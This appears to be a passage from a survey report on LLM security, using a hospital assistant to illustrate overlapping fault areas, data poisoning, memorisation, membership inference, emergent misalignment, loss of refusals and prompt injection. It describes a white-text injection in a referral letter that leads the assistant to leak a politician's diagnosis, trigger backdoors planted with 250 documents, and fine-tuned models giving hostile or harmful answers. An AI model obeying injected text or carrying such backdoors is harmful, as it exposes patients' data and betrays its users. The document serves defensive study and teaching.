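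The appendix has a single list of 31 risks for both training text and chatbot answers, because a regulator who wants to keep certain statements out of the answers has reason to keep them out of the training text too. Any of the first 29 risks makes a piece of training text "illegal and unhealthy". Providers must filter all training data for such material before using it, with methods such as keywords, human spot checks and classifiers (models that sort text into categories). The classifiers cover all 31 risks, and providers generally use them both to filter training data and to judge answers.

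A bad answer can also lead to new training data. When a provider finds a problem while monitoring a running service, it must deal with the problem promptly and improve the model through targeted fine-tuning or similar methods. The bad answer may then be used in training as an example of what the model should not write.

The two risks about accuracy and usefulness count against answers but do not make a source unacceptable. A website full of outdated drug doses could therefore pass the source check, unless a reviewer decided the doses were "false and harmful information".

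According to CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), the standards reflect Chinese leaders' worries about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and the labelling and sampling rules are meant to address those worries. CSET also considers it unclear how closely companies will follow the rules while they rush to develop new models.

Clean training text does not guarantee clean answers. A model can combine harmless facts into harmful advice, or repeat something offensive that a user has just typed. Providers must therefore also check what users enter, and announce that they will suspend service to people who keep entering prohibited material.

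### Four parts and one result

The five areas of large model security overlap because a content fault usually has its cause in one of the other four, which are data, model, application and the underlying system. If the assistant gives a harmful answer because of faulty data, the fault can be filed under content to record what happened or under data to record why.

The other four areas also overlap in places. Weights determine how a model behaves, which concerns the person training it, but they are also large files that the person running the server has to manage. A guideline in the search collection is both data and a working part of the application. Huawei Cloud lists data, content, model and system but has no separate heading for applications, and puts identity checks and web security under system.

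*M3-SafetyBench*, a Chinese test of LLMs by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, avoids the mixture by using two levels. It first separates content security from "functional security", then divides only the functional side into data, model, system and other risks. The two sides need different tests. For content, the researchers assembled more than 170,000 test items and used a specially trained model to judge the open-ended answers. For functional security, they took known flaws from public databases, attacked the systems and had people review the results, because there were fewer cases and the flaws were more complicated.

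A model that scores well for content may do worse in other areas. The Chinese model Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 91.7 out of 100 for content, against 82.9 for Baichuan2-7B-Chat. In the functional tests, where higher scores are worse, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2-7B 4.8 for a data risk and Baichuan2-7B-Chat 3 for a model risk. They published only one functional risk for each of seven models, so this example doesn't prove a pattern.

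### One leaked patient record

Suppose an outsider sends the hospital a referral letter with a sentence hidden in white type that tells any AI system to include a certain politician's diagnosis in the reply. Staff add the letter to the document collection. When a nurse asks the assistant to answer the referral, the assistant treats the hidden sentence as an instruction (a prompt injection), looks up the politician's record and puts the diagnosis in the message. The nurse sends it without noticing.

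If the hospital classifies the leak by where the fault lay, the leak belongs to application security, because the assistant's account could read records unrelated to the nurse's task. If it classifies the leak by where the attack entered, the leak belongs to data security, because nobody checked the letter before it entered the document collection. If it classifies the leak by where the harm appeared, the leak belongs to content security, because the message revealed personal information, which is one of the 31 risks.

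All three classifications are correct, and each is useful to different people. The engineer repairing the assistant needs to know about the account. The office that receives letters needs to know how the hidden text got in. The privacy officer informing the politician mainly needs to know what the message contained and who received it.

A record can leave the hospital by other routes, and the classification changes each time:

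| How the record got out | Where the fault lay | Where the attack entered | Where the harm appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a referral letter | Application | Data | Content |
| The assistant repeats a discharge letter from its fine-tuning data | Data | No attack | Content |
| A stranger copies the logs through an open port | System | System | Data |

When a stranger copies the logs, the patient is harmed just as much, but content security is not involved because every answer the assistant gave may have been proper.

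The right safeguard also depends on how the data leaks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want privacy testers to specify where the data is, because leaks from weights, document collections, logs and tool outputs need different safeguards. Training a model to memorise less will not stop an assistant from fetching a record that the user has no right to see, and controls on fetching will not protect a password that a programmer wrote into the standing instructions.

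### What people mean by "overlap"

When people say that the areas overlap, they may mean any of four relations, which call for different responses.

Sometimes one fault fits two areas. For example, a guideline that gives the wrong dose is both bad data and a faulty part of the application. This is a labelling problem, and the hospital can solve it by agreeing where to file such cases.

There is some evidence of how often this happens, though it is based on a different set of categories. OWASP, a community of software security specialists, publishes a list of ten main risks for LLM applications. When two members of Shifat's team applied the 2025 list to 100 of their advisories, 37 percent needed more than one category. The two agreed well (a kappa of 0.76), so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the overlap. But the 37 percent can't be read as the share of faults that belong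 to two of the five areas, because the ten categories are narrower and several of them would fall within application security. Some advisories also combined a manipulated prompt, unchecked output and excessive permissions, which is closer to a chain of weaknesses than to a single weakness that fits two categories.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. Three LLMs sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories, and people checked samples of the results. For the best categories, 93 percent of the incidents with a given label belonged there. For weaknesses in the databases that RAG systems search, only 13 percent did, largely because the models confused them with poisoning and other damage to data. The same method reproduced only 26 percent of the existing labels on 46 incidents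 that another OWASP group had collected. Poor classifiers explain part of this, but labels were most often correct where a category's definition separated it clearly from its neighbours.

A fault in one area can also cause a fault in another. Lambros and Wilson noticed that many incidents involved both prompt injection and the exposure of an application's hidden instructions, because attackers used the exposed instructions to write a better injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a longer chain, in which a malicious document affects what an assistant retrieves, distorts its summary, triggers a tool and finally hides the evidence in a report. Defenders have to break such a chain, since better labels would not stop it, and they may miss it if they test each part separately.

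One safeguard may serve two areas. For example, the same classifier can filter training text and judge answers, and records of where each document came from help the hospital find bad data and decide which documents the assistant may trust. Sharing a safeguard saves work, but it also means that one failure can affect both areas. If the shared classifier misses a coded insult in the training text, it will probably miss it again in the answers. The human spot checks in the Chinese standard partly defend against this.

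Finally, a safeguard in one area may weaken another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that strict filtering of training data can remove technical material, and a medical model trained without frank text about overdoses may answer questions about them badly. Investigators need logs to see which documents the assistant fetched and which tools it used, but a detailed log is another copy of patient data that somebody could steal. The hospital can limit the damage by removing names and deleting old logs, but investigators will then know less after an incident.

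### Eleven attack families and eight objectives

The survey by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang gives the broadest map of these connections. It divides the life of an LLM system into eight stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training, packaging and supply chain, RAG and memory, prompting and inference, tools and agents, and deployment with maintenance. Three of these stages roughly correspond to the single application stage in the hospital example. They are separate because documents, prompts and tools each let in different attacks.

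They argue that naming an attack is not enough without saying where it occurs. In addition to the poisoning targets in TC260's framework, they list the benchmarks researchers use to test models and the logs defenders rely on. A team that has carefully protected its training set may have done nothing to protect its document collection from poisoning.

In a separate table, they map eleven families of attack to eight security objectives. The objectives are confidentiality, integrity, availability, safety, privacy, fairness, accountability (being able to reconstruct what happened and who was responsible) and agency control (keeping the model within its user's wishes and permissions). A filled cell means the attack often affects that objective directly.

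| Attack family | Objectives marked | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | Availability | 1 |
| Training-data extraction | Confidentiality, privacy | 2 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | Confidentiality, privacy | 2 |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality, integrity | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | Integrity, safety | 2 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Integrity, safety, fairness | 3 |
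| Direct prompt injection | Confidentiality, integrity, safety, privacy, agency control | 5 |
| RAG poisoning | Confidentiality, integrity, safety, privacy, accountability | 5 |
| Indirect prompt injection | All except availability and fairness | 6 |
| Tool misuse | All except fairness | 7 |
| Supply-chain compromise | All except fairness | 7 |

In total, 42 of the 88 cells are filled, and ten of the eleven families affect more than one objective. Attacks that only extract information from a model affect few objectives, while those that reach tools or software components affect nearly all of them. This is plausible because a model that can only write text has fewer ways to do damage than one that can send emails and change records.

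The totals depend on how finely the table divides the objectives. Every family marked for privacy is also marked for confidentiality. If those two columns were merged, 35 of 77 cells would be marked, and eight families rather than ten would affect more than one objective. Fairness has only one mark, probably because the table covers attacks and much unfair treatment by AI systems involves no attacker.

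The marks are the two researchers' judgements from their reading of the literature, not counts of incidents. The researchers left out secondary effects, so an attack may still affect an objective where the cell is empty.

The eight objectives also differ from the five areas. An intruder who steals an administrator's password can read and alter files, which harms both confidentiality and integrity, though the fault may lie entirely in system security. Resource exhaustion affects only one objective, but it can come from an agent calling a resource-intensive tool in a loop (application) or from a flood of requests to an unprotected server (system). The table supports the claim that one attack can do several kinds of damage, but it cannot show how often a fault crosses from one of the five areas into another.

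### Would sorting by cause remove the overlap?

Dropping content as an area and filing every fault under its cause would end the double counting between content and the other four areas. The leaked diagnosis would become an application fault, and an insulting answer would go under data, model or application, depending on its origin. The other three relations would remain, because faults would still cause other faults, and safeguards would still help or hinder one another.

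Many incidents have several causes, so sorting by cause would not give every incident a single label. The politician's diagnosis leaked because nobody checked the letter, the model obeyed text in a document, and the account could read the record. Fixing any one of these would have prevented the leak. To call one of them "the cause", investigators need a rule, such as picking the earliest failure or the one that is easiest to fix, and different rules can put the same leak in different areas.

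Jia and colleagues use a rule of this kind when they ask whether an outsider deliberately triggered the harm. They separate models that unintentionally reveal personal data, such as medical records, from attackers who reconstruct training data from a model's answers. It is an inherent risk if the assistant repeats an old discharge letter to a nurse who asked about something else, but an application risk if it repeats the letter to somebody who was trying to extract it, even though the weights and much of the remedy may be identical. The researchers accept that the two classes influence each other, because outsiders can exploit and amplify weaknesses already in the system.

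Sorting by cause alone would also lose information about harm. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and an engineer at Meta separately sorted 20 AI incidents into the same set of classes. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented, so the mechanism was hallucination and the consequence was legal liability. Both people labelled these two by consequence, and they agreed on all 20 incidents. The sample is small, but it suggests people can agree on labels even where classes overlap, provided they make the same choice between cause and consequence. If sorted by cause, those two incidents would be grouped with every other hallucination, and a lawyer looking for liability cases would have to search through all of them.

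Classifying faults only by cause would also make a regulator's work harder, because an assessor would have to investigate each bad answer before counting it. An assessor can apply the Chinese rule that 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable without knowing why the remaining answers were bad.

Recording several labels for each fault avoids these losses. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) examined 597 software vulnerabilities, kept the 529 that were relevant and well documented, and labelled the lifecycle stage, root cause and impact of each separately. Shifat and colleagues recommend something similar for security advisories, which normally carry a code from a public catalogue of programming mistakes. One of their examples is a flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects LLMs to other language software. The flaw's catalogue code correctly records that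 outside input could run as part of the program, but not that the input could arrive through a prompt template, which is what somebody building an LLM application most needs to know.

Separate labels work only if each is limited to its own question. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of 1,725 risks from published documents, classifies risks separately by cause and by domain, and some risks span several domains. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) objects that some of these domains, such as AI system failures and limitations, are themselves causes, and proposes separate classifications for harms and sources of risk.

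The hospital could do the same and still keep the five areas. If its incident form had separate boxes for the fault, the point of entry and the harm, staff could record the leaked diagnosis under application, data and content instead of having to choose one.

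## How do faults in training data reach the model and its output?

Data security, model security and content security are hardest to separate during training, because training turns text into the weights that produce the output. A fault in the text can therefore affect both the model and its output.

Suppose the vendor has fine-tuned its medical model on 50,000 old discharge letters, and a former patient asks the hospital to delete their letter. The hospital and the vendor both delete their copies. But training on the letter slightly changed a very large number of the model's weights, and the other letters changed many of the same ones, so an engineer can't just remove its effect. The surest remedy is to go back to an earlier version of the model and train again without the letter.

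Training can introduce faults into a model's weights. Someone may tamper with the training text (poisoning), the model may store private or copyrighted text too exactly (memorisation), or fine-tuning may change behaviour largely unrelated to the intended task.

### The number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that, to poison a model, an attacker had to control some share of its training data, such as 0.1 percent. Developers train larger models on more data, so poisoning one would take an enormous number of documents if this were true. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing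 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so a poisoned model would write normally until it met the phrase and then produce nonsense. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some extra runs on more or less data.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text looks random. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

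A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them come to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The main runs used 20 training tokens per weight, which gives these shares:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035 percent | 0.00016 percent |
| Documents an attacker would need for a 0.1 percent share | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

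The attacker succeeded with 250 documents on both the smallest and the largest model. Under the old assumption, the largest would have needed about 22 times as many as the smallest. A random check of 4,000 documents from the larger corpus would almost certainly miss all 250.

Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text. When they put many poisoned examples into the same step, the attack needed more of them overall.

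The pattern also held for two other behaviours. In one test, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. This test is the closest to the vendor's situation, and it suggests adding more clean discharge letters would not protect the medical model from a few bad ones.

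The main finding is still narrow because it concerns gibberish after a trigger, one of the easiest behaviours to plant. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write faulty code or bypass its safety training. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In the German test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

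The share of poisoned data may still matter for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines general quality, measured by how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poisoned share grows. This effect depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed. The two lines of research are compatible because hardly any clean document contains the trigger, so little in the clean data counteracts what the model learns about it, whereas much more clean text counteracts corrupted text about ordinary subjects.

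### Getting past the filters

An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers a greater obstacle than writing enough of them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chances of doing this through comments on public web pages. They simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites.

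Their estimate is the product of three figures. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, 3.4 percent had comments. When the researchers replaced those comments with their own text, 71.9 percent of it survived conversion to plain text. Of the remaining pages, 5.5 percent passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The chance that a poisoned comment on a random page reaches the final data is therefore about 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or 0.13 percent.

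That 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more documents than Dolma 3 takes from Wikipedia. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage. Their 0.13 percent estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't show. It also relies on one public set of filters, and large companies may use stricter ones.

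Graf and colleagues then tested whether such text would change a model. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on web data containing a little text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1 percent of the tokens were poisoned, the largest base model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 percent of tests, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After post-training on clean instructions, these figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 percent. Post-training left about 14 percent of the effect in the largest model and about 40 percent in the smallest, which had 65 million weights.

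This is fairly reassuring if the worry is a mild bias towards one drug company, because post-training on ordinary conversations gives the model plenty of practice at comparing products fairly. It is much weaker evidence about hidden triggers, since those conversations may never include the trigger.

### Text that the model memorises

A model can memorise training text without being attacked. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a model has memorised a training text if it gives that text a higher probability than the text's general predictability can explain. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorised text in its output, and some memorised text may be impossible to extract.

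Memorisation is a by-product of learning to predict the next token. A model can predict much of a discharge letter from general knowledge of English, but it can predict a patient's phone number only by remembering it. A text that appears once in pretraining causes one small adjustment to the weights, which later text may partly undo. Each duplicate pushes the weights in the same direction again. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) lists duplication among the known causes of memorisation, and stresses that models memorise some training texts and not others.

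Companies train their public chatbots not to repeat copyrighted text and often filter the output too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether this was enough for four such services in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

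| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers need a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 percent | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 percent | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 percent | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 percent | Yes |

The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less. They used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment does show that a model's weights can contain a whole book, and that the book can be extracted despite safeguards on both the model and the service around it.

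A famous novel is an extreme case of repeated training text because many websites quote or copy it, while a discharge letter might appear only once, which makes it less likely to be memorized. A vendor could lose this protection by training on the same small collection several times, or by leaving duplicates in it, such as a letter and its corrected version.

A model can also reproduce text from its training data without having memorized it. If it completes "Please return to the emergency department if your symptoms" with "get worse", it has probably just learned how doctors write. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend comparing results on training texts with results on similar texts that the model can't have been trained on. In a test on Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data. The rate for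 comparable passages outside the training data was about a quarter of that, so roughly 24 percent of the apparent extractions were false positives. Longer passages give more reliable evidence, because a model is much less likely to guess 50 tokens correctly than ten.

The same comparison can reveal memorised text that is practically impossible to extract. For some books, Llama 3.1 70B assigned a 50-token passage a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, which is too low for random sampling to produce it in practice but still far higher than expected if the model had never seen the passage. For the hospital, this means a letter could leave a measurable trace in the weights without posing much risk of a leak.

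Fine-tuning can increase the risk later because it sometimes brings out text from earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes researchers who fine-tuned ChatGPT to weaken its chatbot training and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. The articles came from OpenAI's original training data, and the fine-tuning only made them easier to extract. A vendor's fine-tuning could in principle expose text that the developer could not extract in its own tests.

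A German court also ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that works memorised in a model's weights can themselves be infringing copies, regardless of what the model outputs. Ahmed and colleagues note that the ruling is under appeal. If it stands, a company could not defend itself just by filtering its chatbot's output.

### Finding out whether a record was used

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a record was in a model's training data. A record's presence can be sensitive even if its contents stay hidden. If a vendor trained a model only on letters from an HIV clinic, knowing that somebody's letter was among them would suggest that the person was a patient there.

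The strongest methods for testing whether a model was trained on a given record use comparison models. Researchers train many models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models are trained on any given record. They measure how well each model predicts the record, then check whether the target model behaves more like the models trained on it or the others. This takes an enormous amount of computation for LLMs, so most researchers have used weaker methods without comparison models.

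For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 comparison models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to chance, and 1 is perfect. With normal training, in which the model sees each record once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across model sizes, but larger models were not consistently more exposed.

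Weaker membership inference methods often do no better than chance, and the survey by Wang and colleagues reports the same across many model sizes and subjects. This is likely because large models train on more data with fewer passes over it, so each record has less effect on the model (*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, 2025). Some researchers have therefore turned to testing whole datasets, where weak signals from many records add up.

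Some earlier papers reported an AUC of around 0.8. According to Hayes and colleagues, those results are unreliable because the records outside the training data were newer than those in it. An attack could have scored well by recognising recent topics.

Repeating training data makes membership inference easier. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for one pass over a full dataset and got an AUC of 0.620. When they instead made two passes over half the data, keeping the total amount of training equal, the AUC rose to 0.744. Records seen late in training also tended to be more exposed, though record length complicated this. Both results suggest more risk for the discharge letters than for the developer's web pages, since fine-tuning comes last and often involves several passes. However, the experiments covered only pretraining.

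The low average scores are good for privacy but bad for accountability. If a patient suspects that the vendor used their letter without permission, neither of them can prove this way whether it did. Good records of the training set would be far more reliable evidence. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so a model that passes one test still needs the other.

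### Narrow training with wide effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

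Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The researchers concluded that the intention implied by the examples matters as well as their content. A model that learns to insert flaws into a user's code without telling them may also be learning something more general about how to treat people.

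Betley and colleagues report that other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice. Fine-tuning on narrow sets of harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports led to misaligned answers in up to 40 percent of cases. If a careless contractor filled the vendor's dataset with wrong doses, the model might also give misaligned answers to questions that have nothing to do with doses.

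The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards, their score is:

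Shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If the share of bad answers rises from 20 to 60 percent, for instance, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is now bad. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Training on good answers to the same questions produced almost no shift, so the bad answers caused it.

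The two least affected models were also the newest, but it is too early to conclude that developers have solved the problem. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning left parts of it unchanged, which may explain why it was less affected. Ministral-3-14B, at the other end of the range, lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset, and other LLMs judged the answers.

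Most earlier studies used a test of eight general questions that produces a single percentage, and this test can miss the problem entirely. After training on the insecure-code dataset, the eight models averaged zero on those questions, yet discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18. A vendor who ran only this test would have found no problem before releasing the models.

Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a "bad character" the model already learned from its pretraining data, some stress the intention behind the examples, and others point to the training process. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared different training schedules and found none that clearly avoided the effect while teaching the narrow task equally well. It also found that the model's internal activity before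 fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers afterward, which fits the idea that the starting model matters.

Remedies so far are partial. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7 percent of the time after training on risky financial advice. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty as it answered reduced the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent. Domingues and colleagues warn that some remedies only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes normal tests but misbehaves when the right context appears, which is in effect an unintended backdoor.

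### Harmless data and lost refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found that this failure is distinct from emergent misalignment, since the models they fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused them.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which used 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned on five ordinary datasets with no harmful content. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank, but began to answer after training on 1,600 harmless examples of following instructions.

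The kind of data made a large difference. Of the 90 versions trained on general instructions and answers, 81 crossed the ten-point line, compared with only three of the 48 trained on maths problems or medical exam questions. All three were versions of one model trained on maths. General instruction data has helpful answers to all sorts of requests, so it may teach a model to always help, whereas exam questions teach something more specific. The vendor might therefore be safer training on exam questions than on a broad collection of helpful conversations.

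*RefusalGuard* (2026) makes that advice less certain. It reports that ordinary fine-tuning on the same maths dataset substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose refusals survived maths training in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Training settings or scoring may explain the difference, so the vendor can't judge the risk from the kind of data alone.

Cao and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity to find out what had gone wrong. For each original model, they fitted a simple statistical test that uses this activity to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the test worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. At the last point before the answer began, however, the gap between harmful and harmless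 requests had shrunk, to 38 percent of its original size in a typical version with weakened refusals.

So the models could still distinguish a harmful request, but this had less influence on the answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues for a similar explanation and concludes that developers can recover the lost safety. If this is right, a vendor would only have to restore the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, rather than teach the model again what is harmful. *RefusalGuard* describes a way to protect that link during fine-tuning, which preserved much more of the models' safety with little loss in maths performance.

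### Safeguards before, during and after training

Four common safeguards act at different stages, and each leaves a gap:

| Safeguard | Stage | What it does best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Data preparation | Removes text that is visibly toxic, private or illegal | Poison that looks ordinary |
| Deduplication | Data preparation | Reduces memorisation of repeated text | Private text that appears once |
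| Differential privacy | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Limits the influence of any one record | Facts or poison spread over many records |
| Unlearning | After training | Suppresses known unwanted material | Traces that tests can't find |

Filtering by keywords and classifiers works well against content that is harmful in itself, but less well against poison, because poison can be inoffensive text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with natural ones, so the filters hardly distinguished between them. Having another model rewrite the data removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims remained.

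Filters that look at the meaning of training data cannot detect some faults. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a model with emergent misalignment write only sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned a normal model on the rest. About 10 percent of that model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in comparison models. The effect also appeared with maths solutions they had checked for errors and signs of misalignment.

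This happened only when the two models came from the same or closely matched base models. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If two networks start with the same weights and one changes slightly, training the other to imitate it on any data will generally move the other in the same direction. The vendor would be in this position if it used the developer's chat model to write practice conversations and then fine-tuned the same model on them. Because reading the conversations would not be enough, the vendor would also need to know which model wrote them and whether that model was sound.

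**Deduplication** removes exact and near copies, which reduces memorisation. It had no effect on the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied, because the comments appeared on pages that were otherwise different.

**Differential privacy** acts while the model is learning. At each step, the training algorithm caps how much any one record can change the weights and then adds random noise. In its simplest form, this guarantees that for any possible result of training:

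Probability with the letter ≤ e^ε × probability without the letter

The same holds with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. If ε is 0.1, including a patient's letter can make any particular result at most about 10.5 percent more likely, so nobody can learn much about the letter from the model.

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. If ten letters mention the same patient, the exponent becomes 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the limit rises from 1.105 to about 2.7, which is a good reason to remove duplicates first. For 250 poisoned documents, the exponent is 25 and the limit is about 72 billion, which is effectively no guarantee. The noise also makes it harder to learn from rare examples, and rare diseases are often the ones doctors look up.

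**Unlearning** tries to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Engineers typically train the model a little more to make the unwanted text less probable, while trying to leave its other behavior unchanged. This takes much less computation than training a large model again, but it is hard to show that it has worked. Cooper and colleagues point out that failure to extract a text is not evidence that the model has forgotten it, and membership inference is too weak to provide that evidence. Later fine-tuning may also bring out text that a chatbot would not normally repeat, as it did in the *New York Times* example.

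If a patient withdraws consent, the vendor can go back to the developer's original chat model and repeat the fine-tuning without that patient's letter, using a small fraction of the computation needed for pretraining. The developer would have to repeat pretraining to remove a record used there. It is therefore safest to keep personal records out of pretraining, and to fine-tune on them only if the model has to learn from them. If the assistant only needs to look up a record, the hospital can leave it in the document collection, where staff can delete it, although documents fetched during use bring their own risks.

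## How do faults cross between model, application and system in use?

The hospital's assistant reads text from many sources, some outside the hospital, and other programs act on what it writes. A fault can therefore move from a document to the model and then to a tool within a single request. Faults also move the other way, from a badly configured machine to the model and its data.

### Instructions and data in one stream

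The vendor's standing instructions, the nurse's question and any fetched letter reach the LLM as one sequence of tokens. The program that joins them may mark where the letter begins and ends with labels, but the labels are tokens too. Post-training has taught the LLM to follow instructions, and no separate part of the network checks who wrote them.

Prompt injection exploits this. In a direct injection, the attacker types the malicious instruction into the assistant. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant and plants the instruction in something it will read later, such as a web page, an email or the referral letter with a sentence in white type. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also describe instructions stored in an assistant's memory and instructions returned by a tool.

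Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because an injected instruction may break none of the model's safety rules. "Send the discharge summary to this address" is a normal request from a nurse and contains nothing for a harmful-content filter to catch. When it is injected, the request is harmful only because of who wrote it, which the model cannot reliably determine.

An LLM produces only text. In an agent, the surrounding program looks for requests in an agreed format, such as a booking with a date and a patient number, and carries them out with the permissions of the agent's account. An agent's model may be no easier to fool than a plain chatbot's, so the application and the system account for the greater damage when an agent is fooled.

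### The confused deputy

Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. The person who wrote the referral letter cannot open the politician's medical record, but the assistant's account can. If the assistant obeys the letter, that person gets the record without stealing a password or breaking into a server. The access log shows an authorised account reading a record on a working day, so the hospital's usual checks may find nothing wrong.

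In ordinary software, programmers can fix a confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf each request is made. An LLM cannot do this reliably, because the request and the document reach it in the same stream. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025).

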